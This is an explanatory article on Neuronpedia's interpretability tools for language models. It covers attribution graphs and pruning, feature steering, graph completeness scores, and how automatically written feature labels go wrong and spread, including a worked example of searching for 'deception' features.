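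If a Texas feature has an activation of 6, and each unit adds 0.5 to the input of a feature that promotes "Austin", the edge between them is 3. If a "capital" feature also contributes 2 and an error node contributes 1, the "Austin" feature's total input is 6, half of it from the Texas feature. The edges into a feature always add up to its input before the step that sets low values to zero. An edge is negative when one feature suppresses another.

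A single backward pass through the model gives all the edges into one target, so the software doesn't have to test every pair of features. It starts from the most likely next tokens, either the top ten or enough to make up 95 percent of the probability, whichever is fewer. *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the library's page on the Python software index PyPI, gives a default limit of 7,500 feature nodes per graph.

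### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the software ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and removes the weak ones. It replaces each edge with its absolute value and scales the edges into each node to add up to 1. If A now stands for the table of all these scaled edges, the total influence of every node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

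Here I is the identity matrix. The first term covers direct edges, the second covers two-step paths, and so on. In the example above, the Texas feature supplies half of the input to the feature that promotes "Austin". If the "Austin" feature supplies 40 percent of the input to the output token, the path through both features has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

By default, the software keeps the highest-ranked nodes that together account for 80 percent of the influence on the output. It then keeps the edges that account for 98 percent of what remains. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand. They show the effect on a graph for an invented acronym, "IASG", where completeness (a score explained below) measures how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for:

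| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90 percent | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80 percent (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70 percent | 27 | 0.58 |

Someone who sees only the 27-node version could miss a second route that is obvious in the 236-node version. The link to Hanna and colleagues' Dallas graph sets an even lower threshold of 60 percent.

Ranking features by influence has better evidence behind it than any particular cutoff does. Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's output changed. A feature's influence predicted the size of the change better than its direct edge to the output did, and much better than its activation did.

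The joint review that Neuronpedia published with four other organisations in August 2025 also found that some pruning works better than training transcoders with so few active features that their graphs are small from the start. The best results came from training transcoders with about five to ten times as many active features as the researchers wanted in the final graph, then pruning.

### Reading the Dallas graph

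The viewer lays out the prompt's tokens from left to right and the model's layers from bottom to top, with the predicted tokens at the top. Each node is one feature at one token, so a feature active on two tokens appears twice. Clicking a node shows its strongest inputs and outputs and opens the feature's dashboard.

The Dallas example comes from Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Hanna and colleagues reproduced it in Gemma-2-2B. Their link selects 26 nodes: three words of the prompt, the output "Austin" and 22 feature nodes. The path begins at the word "Dallas", where six features in layers 4 to 20 share the label "Texas", a word that isn't in the prompt.

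The word "capital" has five features, in layers 1 to 15, and "state" has two. The remaining features are on "is", the last word, where the model produces its answer. Four of these, in layers 7 to 21, are labeled "capital cities / say a capital city". The last node is "Austin". The model appears to identify the state from the city and combine it with the request for a capital.

The joint review also describes "shortcut" paths in the graph that go from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas. Gemma-2-2B may therefore have learned a direct association between the two cities as well as the two-step route. The edges give estimates of how much each route contributed on this prompt, but they can't show whether either would have been enough on its own.

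The interpretation of the graph also depends on how its nodes are labelled. One of the "say a capital city" nodes is feature 5943 in layer 21, apparently the same Gemma Scope feature that Lin used to demonstrate a labelling method for graph nodes. The older method had described the feature as a mixture of locations, political words and code, while the new one labelled it "cities". Neither label contains the word "capital", which Hanna and colleagues added when they grouped the nodes.

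### Grouping nodes into supernodes

Users select the nodes they consider important, and the viewer copies them to a separate panel called a subgraph. In the library's own viewer, users can hold G and click several nodes to combine them into a supernode, which they can then label. An edge between two supernodes is a weighted average of what the nodes in the second receive from the nodes in the first.

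The web address stores the whole subgraph, including the groups and their labels, so users can share it by copying the link. Neuronpedia also has buttons for saving and loading subgraphs. Since late 2025, users have been able to download a graph with its labels, or click "Remix" to edit its prompt and generate a new graph.

Some grouping is unavoidable because individual features are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues collected 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. In another graph, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts, although the acronym in the prompt depended only on the word starting with D.

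Users decide which nodes to group together after they have seen the answer. In the Dallas graph, feature 15589 in layer 20 is active on both "Dallas" and "is". Hanna and colleagues put the "Dallas" node in the Texas group and left the "is" node ungrouped. In a graph about Michael Jordan's sport, Ameisen and colleagues included a feature that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to Jordan, because it was active on his name in that prompt. Both choices are defensible, but another reader could have grouped the nodes differently and explained the model's behavior somewhat differently.

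Ameisen and colleagues accept that grouping features is partly subjective. They tried automatic methods, such as clustering features with similar directions, but none could produce all the groups they needed. They also leave out nodes they consider boring, such as those that indicate a maths problem, and don't measure how well the remaining subgraph explains the output.

Their work on addition shows how easily a group of features can get the wrong name. For sums of two numbers, they could plot a feature's activation on every possible input to see exactly what it responded to. Before doing so, they had thought that a feature responding to numbers ending in 6 and 9 was about results ending in 5, because of the text that followed it in the examples. Most subjects can't be checked this completely. Later independent projects have tried to automate the grouping.

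### Testing a graph by changing features

Neuronpedia added steering to its graphs in August 2025. Lin demonstrated it on the Dallas prompt by suppressing one supernode at a time. Suppressing "capital" made the model answer "Texas", and suppressing "Texas" made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York. Users can also add a feature that isn't in the graph. When Lin added one for California, the answer became "Sacramento".

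Lin called the first two results strong evidence for this interpretation, though not proof. The Albany result is more informative because the model still named a state capital, but for a different state. Random damage to the model would be less likely to do this. Lin didn't report a control test with unrelated features.

Hanna and colleagues published probabilities for a similar test. They made a second graph for a prompt about Oakland and found features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, multiplied the Texas features' activations by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44 to 9 percent, and "Sacramento" came first with 30 percent. (The chart of these results has a slightly different prompt, "The state containing Dallas has its capital in".)

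They also tried the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", which the model normally completes with the Spanish word for basketball. When they reversed the features for Spanish, the model continued in English and still wrote about basketball. This supports their view that the model handles the language and the sport at least partly separately.

These steering tests are weaker evidence than they seem. When attention is frozen, steering almost automatically confirms a direct edge between two features, since the edge and the test use the same weights. Steering is a better test of later steps in the graph. For example, if the graph shows a Dallas feature acting on a Texas feature, which acts on an Austin feature, suppressing Dallas should also weaken Austin. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative multiples of their activations to change the output, and they usually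 reported the range of layers with the largest effect. They suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism, so setting them to zero leaves the rest working.

Anthropic's researchers also compared the graphs with the model more systematically. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. In a broader test, they changed activations in both the model and its stand-in. The resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but diverged more with each further layer, so short paths in a graph are more trustworthy than long ones. These figures are for Anthropic's 18-layer model, and graphs for Gemma or Qwen could be better or worse.

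### Replacement and completeness scores

Neuronpedia reports that it has shown two scores below each subgraph since late 2025. Both measure how much of the calculation passes through interpretable nodes and how much comes from errors.

The replacement score follows paths all the way from the output back to where they begin, which is either a word of the prompt or an error node:

replacement = influence from prompt tokens / (influence from prompt tokens + influence from error nodes)

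The completeness score is the share of each node's immediate inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over the graph, with more weight for nodes that have more influence on the output.

In a chain of five edges from a prompt token to the output, each node might receive 90 percent of its input from the node before it and 10 percent from an error. Completeness would then be 0.9, the explained share at every step. The replacement score would be only 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, because a path counts in full only if it avoids errors at all five steps.

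A low replacement score means that much of the output depends on influences that can't be traced back to the prompt. If completeness is high, the individual steps may still be well explained. If both scores are low, even the important nodes receive much of their input from errors. For a subgraph, a low score may just mean that the user selected few nodes, because the calculation counts omitted nodes as errors.

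Ameisen and colleagues compared two graphs for a prompt about contacting patent examiners, which their model completes with "telephone". The graph built with cross-layer transcoders scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while the one built with per-layer transcoders scored 0.37 and 0.78. Path length probably explains much of the difference. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

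Shorter paths are easier to read, but they can hide steps the model takes. For a prompt that matches capitals with countries, the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening one another across several layers. The cross-layer graph collapsed the Copenhagen features into layer 1, so it did not show this reinforcement. If the model does work by repeated reinforcement, the cross-layer graph is less faithful than the per-layer graph, even though it scores better.

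The joint review found another case where the score and accuracy did not improve together. Researchers trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders further to bring the stand-in's predictions closer to the model's. KL divergence, which measures the gap between the two sets of predictions, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

### One prompt at a time

Neuronpedia's joint review compares an attribution graph to an execution trace, the record of what a program did on one input. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

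The graphs' account of addition also differs from other research. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs contain "lookup table" features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. The joint review suggests that transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure into many separate features, because they are trained to preserve information but not its shape. Ameisen and colleagues see less of a conflict, arguing that their features amount to high- and low-precision versions of the same method.

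Goodfire had a similar experience with GPT-2 and the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next number should be greater than 11. Some features were active only when the first year ended in a number close to 11. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. An earlier study using other methods had described the mechanism somewhat differently. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* concludes that the results support the method but suggest that the way it divides up a model's mechanisms may be particular to the method. The joint review recommends comparing graphs for many related prompts, though there was no standard way to merge them in 2025.

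Comparing prompts also helps find features that matter because they are inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which familiar names suppress. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan doesn't show these features because it includes only active ones, so the researchers found them by making a second graph for an invented person, Michael Batkin. Neuronpedia's "Remix" button makes such comparisons easy, but the user still has to think of the right second prompt.

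### More models

At first, Neuronpedia could generate graphs only for Gemma-2-2B. In June 2025, it began to accept graphs that researchers had made elsewhere. Researchers upload each graph as a JSON file, and a validation page lists any errors or missing fields. Goodfire contributed a graph for GPT-2 Small, and EleutherAI, which had written its own graph library, contributed one for a small research model called Gelu-4L.

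Graphs for Qwen3-4B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, followed in August 2025. Prompts were limited to 64 tokens, which is too short for most of the reasoning such a model produces. In January 2026, Chanin and colleagues announced graphs for Gemma 3 and a version of circuit-tracer that works with any model in Hugging Face's Transformers library once the user writes a short mapping of the model's parts.

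The model also needs transcoders for all its MLP layers, and these take a lot of computing time to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer set with 2 million features for Gemma-2-2B would take about 210 hours to train on an H100, a high-end GPU. A set for Gemma-2-9B, with 5 million features and three times as much training text, would take about 3,800 hours. PyPI lists transcoders for models up to Gemma 3 27B. Most of the published examples come from much smaller models, and the joint review concedes that their behaviour is often less interesting than Claude's.

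### Adding attention

In the Dallas graph, the Texas features are on the word "Dallas", but the model gives its answer after "is". Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what attention moved from "Dallas" to "is" but not why "is" attended to "Dallas".

For some prompts, the graphs leave out what a reader would most want to know, and Ameisen and colleagues called them "essentially useless" in many such cases. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a passage that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The graph traced the answer "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but it didn't show that the model attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt". Older methods could show this in small models. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but left out how the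 model identified 1945 as the right year.

OpenMOSS, the team behind Llama Scope, extended the method to cover attention. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in April that visitors could generate these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. The graphs combine transcoders for the MLP layers with low-rank sparse attention (LORSA), which represents the attention layers' computation as sparse features. The viewer draws LORSA features as triangles and transcoder features as circles.

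Selecting a triangle opens a dashboard that shows which earlier tokens the attention feature draws on. A separate list, called QK tracing, shows which features, individually and in pairs, caused the attention feature to attend from one token to another. Pairs matter because attention depends on a match between something at the current token and something at the earlier one. In the Aunt Sally passage, an ideal result would pair a feature for the current "Aunt" with one that marks "Sally" as the word after an earlier "Aunt".

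With 100 active features at each of two tokens, there are 10,000 possible feature pairs, so the viewer lists only the strongest. The attention features are also learned approximations, with their own labels and errors. Lin and colleagues included a new version of the Dallas graph in their announcement but no replacement or completeness scores, so it is unclear how much more of the model's calculation the added nodes explain.

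## How hosted labels go wrong and how the errors spread

In June 2025, Lin published corrections to some of Neuronpedia's labels. A feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B was labelled "citation numbers", but in its strongest examples the next token was always "8". The old label for the layer 21 feature mentioned with the Dallas graph mixed several topics, although the tokens the feature promoted most were all cities. In both cases, a language model had generated the label from real activations, but the label described only part of them. Many wrong labels probably arise this way, fitting the evidence given to the labelling model but not the rest of the feature's behaviour.

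### What makes a label wrong

Most labels are based on a handful of passages that activate the feature most strongly. The labelling model gets no examples of weaker activations, or of similar text that leaves the feature inactive. Huang and colleagues describe a GPT-2 XL neuron that GPT-4 had labelled "days of the week". The neuron was active in a sentence about a music class every Wednesday evening, but it was also active in one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, and inactive on "Thursday" in a sentence about groceries.

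A label can be both too broad and too narrow. GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to proper names, specifically those of mathematicians, scientists and artists. The neuron was active in a sentence about Einstein's theory but not on Stephen Hawking's name, so the label was too broad. It was also too narrow, because the neuron was active in a sentence about a software engineer that named nobody.

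Overly broad labels seem to be common. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, report that language models often write generic summaries, and that changing the prompt or the labelling model can change the label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model a feature's examples and asked it to write new passages that would activate the feature. Adding an automatic label to the examples made the new passages less likely to activate it. After reading some of the passages, the researchers blamed labels that were too general and imprecise.

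A single label may also have to cover several unrelated meanings. In *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), language models listed every plausible cause of a neuron's activations, split the list into single conditions and grouped similar ones. This gave an average of 2.2 to 2.5 meanings per neuron in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, and 4.5 to 5.5 in Llama-3.1-8B. Writing a label for each meaning and revising it based on its score raised scores by about 0.05 to 0.10. The counts are rough because the method starts from a deliberately broad list and grouping the conditions differently would change the numbers. Autoencoder features should have less of this problem.

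The "8" feature's label described its input, although the clearest pattern was in what came next. Neuronpedia's older method, adapted from OpenAI's, showed the labelling model the tokens on which a feature was active. For this feature, those were the tokens before the 8, and the best label that even Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced was "citation numbers".

Lin's new method, *np_max-act-logits*, gives the labelling model two more lists: the tokens that immediately follow the strongest activations and the tokens the feature promotes most. If the following tokens share a pattern, the model must write "say" followed by the pattern. This rule produced the label "say 8", even though the promoted tokens had nothing to do with the number. For the layer 21 feature, the promoted tokens were the useful evidence, and the new label was "cities". Lin also instructs the model to be brief and gives examples of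 padding to avoid, which reduced a third feature's 23-word description to "sounds".

Lin warned that the method might miss subtle patterns in longer texts, because it favours short answers and often works from lists of tokens without their full context. He had not yet found an example. The "cities" label shows another weakness, because it describes what the feature promotes but, without the word "say", looks like a description of what activates it. Someone searching for features that respond to text about cities could easily choose it by mistake. The old mixture of locations, politics and code may have been a fair, if untidy, description of when the feature is active.

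### Testing labels on new text

Huang and colleagues tested whether highly rated labels were accurate on text the labelling model had not seen. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 by OpenAI's method. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a sentence. They also searched a large collection of text for whatever activated each neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit the label. They checked the test sentences by hand and found more than 95 percent valid.

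On average, the neurons were active on 64 percent of the words and phrases that fit their labels. Only 50 percent of the text that activated them fit the label. The harmonic mean of the two figures, known as the F1 score, is

F1 = 2 × 0.64 × 0.50 / (0.64 + 0.50) ≈ 0.56

Labels paired with random neurons scored 0, so GPT-4's labels contained real information. But OpenAI's score did not help identify the most accurate ones, as its correlation with F1 was −0.1. This is partly because all the labels had OpenAI scores between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little variation to correlate with F1. The test is also strict, because it counts any activation above zero.

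A second experiment tested whether the model uses the neurons as their labels suggest. The researchers took a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the neuron's activation with its value from a similar prompt about another year. If the neuron carried the year, the model's answer should have changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons played this role.

These figures are for neurons and probably overstate the error rate for autoencoder features, which EleutherAI's *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found much more interpretable. The paper also introduced tests that take less compute. In detection, a language model receives a label and several passages and decides which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, the passages have certain tokens marked, and the model decides whether the feature was active on those tokens. A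 vague label such as "scientific writing" could do well in detection and badly in fuzzing.

EleutherAI's intervention scoring instead rates a label by how changing the feature affects the model's output. It can explain features that the other tests miss, probably including many like "say 8". Feldhus and Kopf caution that when one language model scores another's labels, a high score may reflect the scorer's skill at spotting patterns more than the quality of the label.

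The choice of test can also decide which labels look better. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), GPT-5 mini labelled the features in attribution graphs and then grouped them by their labels. The researchers compared its groups with human-made ones from 15 graphs in the circuit-tracer library. In one test, a language model was given a description of a group and had to pick which of ten feature labels belonged to it. It succeeded 80.8 percent of the time for the automatic groups made from each graph's top 50 features, and 66.6 percent for the human ones. In another, it had to pick the five passages out of ten that activated the group's features, and it scored 81.7 percent for the automatic groups and 81.8 percent for the human ones. The automatic groups did better only in the test that used labels, and GPT-5 mini had also used labels to form those groups.

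SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark whose authors include Lin, Joseph Bloom and Curt Tigges, scores whole autoencoders, so a good result doesn't guarantee that any particular label on Neuronpedia is right. In its labelling test, a language model writes labels for features and then uses them to predict activations on new text. Other tests cover reconstruction, whether a single feature can identify a given concept, and what happens when researchers remove features.

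A good labelling score doesn't guarantee a good autoencoder either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports SAEBench results for autoencoders trained on 5 million to 500 million activations. More data did not consistently improve the labelling scores. Choosing the training activations for variety rather than at random improved these scores in 79 percent of comparisons but made reconstruction worse.

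### When no label would fit

A new label can't fix a feature that responds erratically. Tian and colleagues separated this problem from bad labelling by testing features without using their labels. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a feature, asked for ten similar ones, and measured the share of new passages that also activated it, which they call the feature's sensitivity. The label is at fault if the feature activates on the new passages but not on text written to fit the label, whereas a feature that stays inactive on the new passages is itself unreliable.

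One test used a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about a million features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Of the 1,347 features with a labelling score of at least 0.9, 82 (6 percent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. To check that the new passages were fair tests, human raters compared some of the failed ones with the original examples, without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79 percent of the failed passages indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 percent of real passages.

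The problem is worse in larger autoencoders. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for autoencoders with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. These averages could be too high because the researchers left out features that were rare or that stopped responding when they shortened the passages. This excluded 79 percent of the features sampled from the largest autoencoders.

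Feature absorption, a known cause of low sensitivity, results from the sparsity penalty. For example, a passage about algebra might produce an activation vector that is the sum of a "mathematics" direction and an "algebra" direction, both of length 1 and at right angles. With a separate feature for each direction, the activations add up to 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them can rebuild the same vector with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the single feature, and the mathematics feature stays inactive on algebra. That feature could still be labelled "mathematics", since all its examples would be mathematical, but anyone who used it to find mathematical text would miss the algebra. Ghosh and colleagues found that training on up to 100 times as much data did not consistently reduce absorption.

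In other cases, the feature responds reliably, but to something simpler than its label suggests. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this for reasoning features in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, though they did not use hosted labels. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features whose activations best distinguished step-by-step reasoning from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of each feature's strongest tokens into the web text. This noticeably raised the activation of 45 to 90 percent of the features, depending on the combination.

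The researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to test whether 248 of the remaining features detected reasoning. For each feature, the model proposed a pattern that the feature might detect, wrote text that had this pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased real reasoning to remove the pattern. None of the 248 features passed the test. Many responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks".

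Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this. Their simplified model assumes that reasoning text always contains a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", along with a part of average size b that varies across k − 1 directions. With a sparsity penalty of λ, the features keep on average at most this share of the varying part, measured by squared length:

√(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / 2b

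If λ is half of b, the limit is 48 percent for 16 directions and 1.4 percent for 100. Spreading the varying part over more directions makes its component in each one smaller, and the penalty sets small components to zero. The cue is concentrated in one direction, so the penalty is less likely to remove it.

The researchers acknowledge that these results don't rule out models representing reasoning across many features together. The test was also very demanding, since Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and many features with useful labels might fail it too. Still, calling a feature "reasoning" is a much larger claim than calling it "phrases that introduce a solution", and readers can't tell which label is right from a list of top passages.

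Some features may have no natural description. Liu and Deng argue in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) that a feature can matter mainly by changing where the next layer attends, even if it has no clear connection to particular words. They looked for features whose ten most promoted tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors, and whose effect was concentrated on a few tokens. About 24 percent of the features in Gemma-2-2B and 26 percent in Gemma-2-9B passed all three tests.

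The other three quarters may still be meaningful. Liu and Deng set each cut-off at the median for one layer, so at most half of that layer's features could have passed. A feature for an abstract idea might also promote words with unrelated spellings. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) questions whether many neurons have a single correct label, partly because words can't capture some patterns. It therefore describes scoring a label by its similarity to a supposedly correct one as unreliable.

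Even an accurate label for a reliable feature may be weak evidence of what a model has learned, as Anthropic's test on a model with random weights suggested. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that features from randomly initialised Pythia models were about as interpretable, by automatic scoring, as features from trained ones. A high labelling score therefore can't show that training produced the feature.

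A feature may also depend on how the autoencoder was trained. Ghosh and colleagues compared the features of a Gemma-2-2B autoencoder trained on 500 million activations with those of similar autoencoders trained on less data. They found close matches for 2 percent of the features when the other autoencoder was trained on 5 million activations, and for 29 percent when it was trained on 50 million. A label that is correct for one autoencoder may therefore describe a feature that has no counterpart in another autoencoder for the same layer.

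### A search for deception

Even a small rate of labeling errors can make most results wrong in a search for a rare concept. Suppose an autoencoder has 16,384 features, five of which concern deception, and a label search finds four of them. If 0.5 percent of the other 16,379 features are mislabeled "deception", the search also returns about 82 wrong results. Only four of the 86 results, or about 5 percent, are right, even though more than 99 percent of all features are correctly classified as concerning deception or not.

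In general, the share of correct hits is

correct share = rn / (rn + e(N − n))

Here N is the number of features, n is the number that really concern the topic, r is the share of those that the search finds, and e is the share of off-topic features that wrongly carry the label. Reducing e from 0.5 to 0.05 percent would leave about eight wrong results, so a third of all results would be correct.

The real value of e is unknown and depends on the topic. If 30 percent of all labels were wrong but the errors were spread evenly over 1,000 topics, e would be 0.03 percent and almost half of the hits would be right. But errors probably aren't spread evenly, because labelling models tend to reuse certain phrases, and a passage from a crime novel or a court report could suggest "deception" for many different reasons. For a common topic, such as programming, the same error rate would do much less harm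 because there would be many more correct hits.

### Where a wrong label goes

A visitor who opens the 86 dashboards could discard many of the wrong results. The errors are harder to catch once people use the labels outside the site or in a larger analysis.

Users see the label first when they point at a node in an attribution graph. Lin ran the new labelling method on layers 16 to 25 of the Gemma-2-2B transcoders, and its labels became the default there. If each label has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, a graph with 22 feature nodes, like the Dallas one, has only about a 10 percent chance (0.9²²) of having no wrong labels. Neighbouring nodes may help the user spot a mistake, but the user may also interpret them in a way that makes the wrong label seem right. Any wrong labels also remain in downloaded graphs.

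Programs that use the API may never show anyone the dashboards. Lin reported a record of 100,000 API calls in one day in June 2025. A program could request the strongest features for a thousand texts and pass their labels to a language model, which would write a summary without seeing any of the examples. The public exports make this possible on a larger scale.

Patel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write new labels instead of using the stored ones. For each feature, it used five of Neuronpedia's example passages and the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses. On 100 prompts about the capitals of states and countries, the method found a group of features for the unstated state or country in 97 cases. Suppressing those groups made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely, so the labels were good enough for that task. On arithmetic, they were too coarse to show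 the structure that other research had found.

The same researchers then labelled graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia prompts and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each graph was. They looked at the top ten themselves and found two worth presenting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model completed "the North" with "Fork", although the prompt didn't mention water. A labelling error could have hidden other discoveries, because nobody would have looked at a graph whose labels made it seem dull.

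Researchers who choose features by their labels can also carry labeling errors into their results. AxBench is probably the clearest documented case. The paper drew a conclusion about autoencoders, but it also partly measured the accuracy of the Neuronpedia labels its concepts were based on.

Other papers quote labels as evidence. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary autoencoders tend to find superficial features. One of their examples is a Gemma-2-2B feature that Neuronpedia labels "the phrase 'The' at the start of sentences". If the label describes only the text that activates the feature most strongly, the feature could be less superficial than the label suggests. Their argument doesn't depend on this one feature, because they also trained classifiers to measure how much information about meaning and grammar different autoencoders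 capture.

Errors could also spread through models trained to write labels from Neuronpedia's exports. Such a model would probably average out random mistakes but copy systematic ones, such as describing the token a feature activates on when the feature predicts the next token. If people then used the model to label Neuronpedia's unlabelled features, the same mistakes would appear on new pages. No published study seems to have measured this.

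There are few documented cases of a wrong label leading to a wrong conclusion. This may mean that researchers usually check the features that matter to them, as Tian and colleagues did when they noticed that labels were making their test passages worse. It may also mean that nobody looks for such errors after publication. The available evidence can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What protects a careful user

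A visitor can sometimes tell from a second label that the first is incomplete, as with "lens" and the longer description of camera equipment. But two labels that agree may share an error, because both models usually worked from the same passages, the ones that activate the feature most strongly. Agreement is better evidence if one label is based on the feature's activations and the other on its effect on the output.

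Neuronpedia names the method and model beside each label, which can help visitors recognise its likely faults. A label from *oai_token-act-pair*, the older method, may describe the input of a "say" feature, and a very short label from *np_max-act-logits* may leave out context. Few visitors outside the field will know these differences, and the method's name doesn't show whether a particular label is right.

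Neither label for the "lens" feature appears with a score, and Huang and colleagues' results suggest that even a simulation score above 0.8 is not enough to rely on. A more informative display would show how often the feature activates on text that fits the label and, separately, how often the text that activates it fits the label. It would also need to show the number of test passages, because a label with a perfect result on ten passages could still be wrong often.

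Live inference offers the best protection because the visitor chooses the text. In the deception example, a researcher could use the API to run the 86 features on deceptive and honest passages. If true deception features pass this test 90 percent of the time and wrong ones pass 5 percent of the time, about 3.6 true features and 4.1 wrong ones would remain. A second test with the same error rates would leave about 3.2 true features and 0.2 wrong ones, so about 94 percent of the remaining features would be true deception features.

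The second test has to differ enough from the first to catch mistakes the first one misses. If every deceptive passage mentions money, features for money could pass both tests. The tests also can't recover the fifth deception feature, whose label didn't match the search, but an inference search on deceptive passages might find it.

In late 2025, Neuronpedia itself tried to fix labels on a large scale by relabeling part of Gemma Scope. Its newsletter, *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, lists autoencoders in two sizes for each of five layers of Gemma-2-2B, five of Gemma-2-9B and three of Gemma-2-9B-IT. Together they have about 1.6 million features, but Neuronpedia promised new labels only for "many" of them. The labeling method was designed for models that reason before answering, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

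Better labelling models may well have removed many of the vague descriptions, but the newsletter gives no accuracy figures for the old or new labels, so the size of the improvement is unknown. In Gemma-2-2B, the relabelling covered only even-numbered layers from 16 to 24, so someone who compares layers 19 and 20 may see a difference that comes from the labelling method rather than the model. Relabelling also can't make a feature more sensitive or undo absorption.

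### Papers that cite old labels

When a feature is relabelled, readers can lose access to the label that a published claim relied on. The feature that Bhalla and colleagues quote is in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, in one of the autoencoders on the relabelling list. Their footnote links to the dashboard and gives the feature's number, but not the date, the method or the model that wrote the label. If the label has changed, a reader who follows the link might think Bhalla and colleagues misquoted it.

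How relabelling affects a paper depends on how the paper used the label. Results that depend only on activations or steering are unaffected, because relabelling doesn't change the autoencoder. A paper that used the label only to find a feature, then tested the feature independently, should also be unaffected. But if a paper counted how many labels mentioned a topic, the count may now be different, and repeating the search could return other features. The paper may still correctly report what was on the site at the time, even though its conclusion about the model no longer holds.

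Replacing the old labels in a benchmark such as AxBench would create a different test, so scores for later methods would no longer be comparable with the published ones. Researchers therefore have a good reason to keep using a fixed copy, even if some of its labels are wrong. They could run the benchmark with the new labels as a separate version and report both results.

If a dashboard no longer shows the old label, readers would need an earlier export or a copy saved by the paper's authors. Authors can avoid this problem by saving a dated copy of the whole dashboard, including the example passages, with their results.

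## Text translators, lenses and attention-head viewers, 2026

Between May and November 2026, Neuronpedia added several tools that don't depend on stored feature labels. Two of them turn an activation from the visitor's own text into sentences or a list of words. This avoids outdated labels, but the output can still be wrong, and it comes without the example passages that let visitors check a label.

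### Turning activations into sentences

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe in plain English what a model is representing at one token. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni, Ong and colleagues developed the method with Anthropic, and Neuronpedia put it online in May. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, describe a pair of models, an activation verbalizer (AV) and an activation reconstructor (AR):

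z = AV(h)

ĥ = AR(z)

The verbalizer takes an activation vector h and writes a text z. From that text alone, the reconstructor produces ĥ, an estimate of h. The closer ĥ is to h, the better the text scores, so the pair can learn mostly without human examples of good explanations. A sparse autoencoder works similarly, but it represents the vector with features instead of text.

On Neuronpedia, visitors can chat with Gemma 3 27B or Llama 3.3 70B and ask for an explanation of any token. They can also edit the model's reply, such as changing "cat" to "dog", and see how the explanation changes. Each NLA reads only one layer (41 in Gemma, 53 in Llama), about two thirds of the way through the model. The API allows 120 requests an hour, with up to 16 tokens each.

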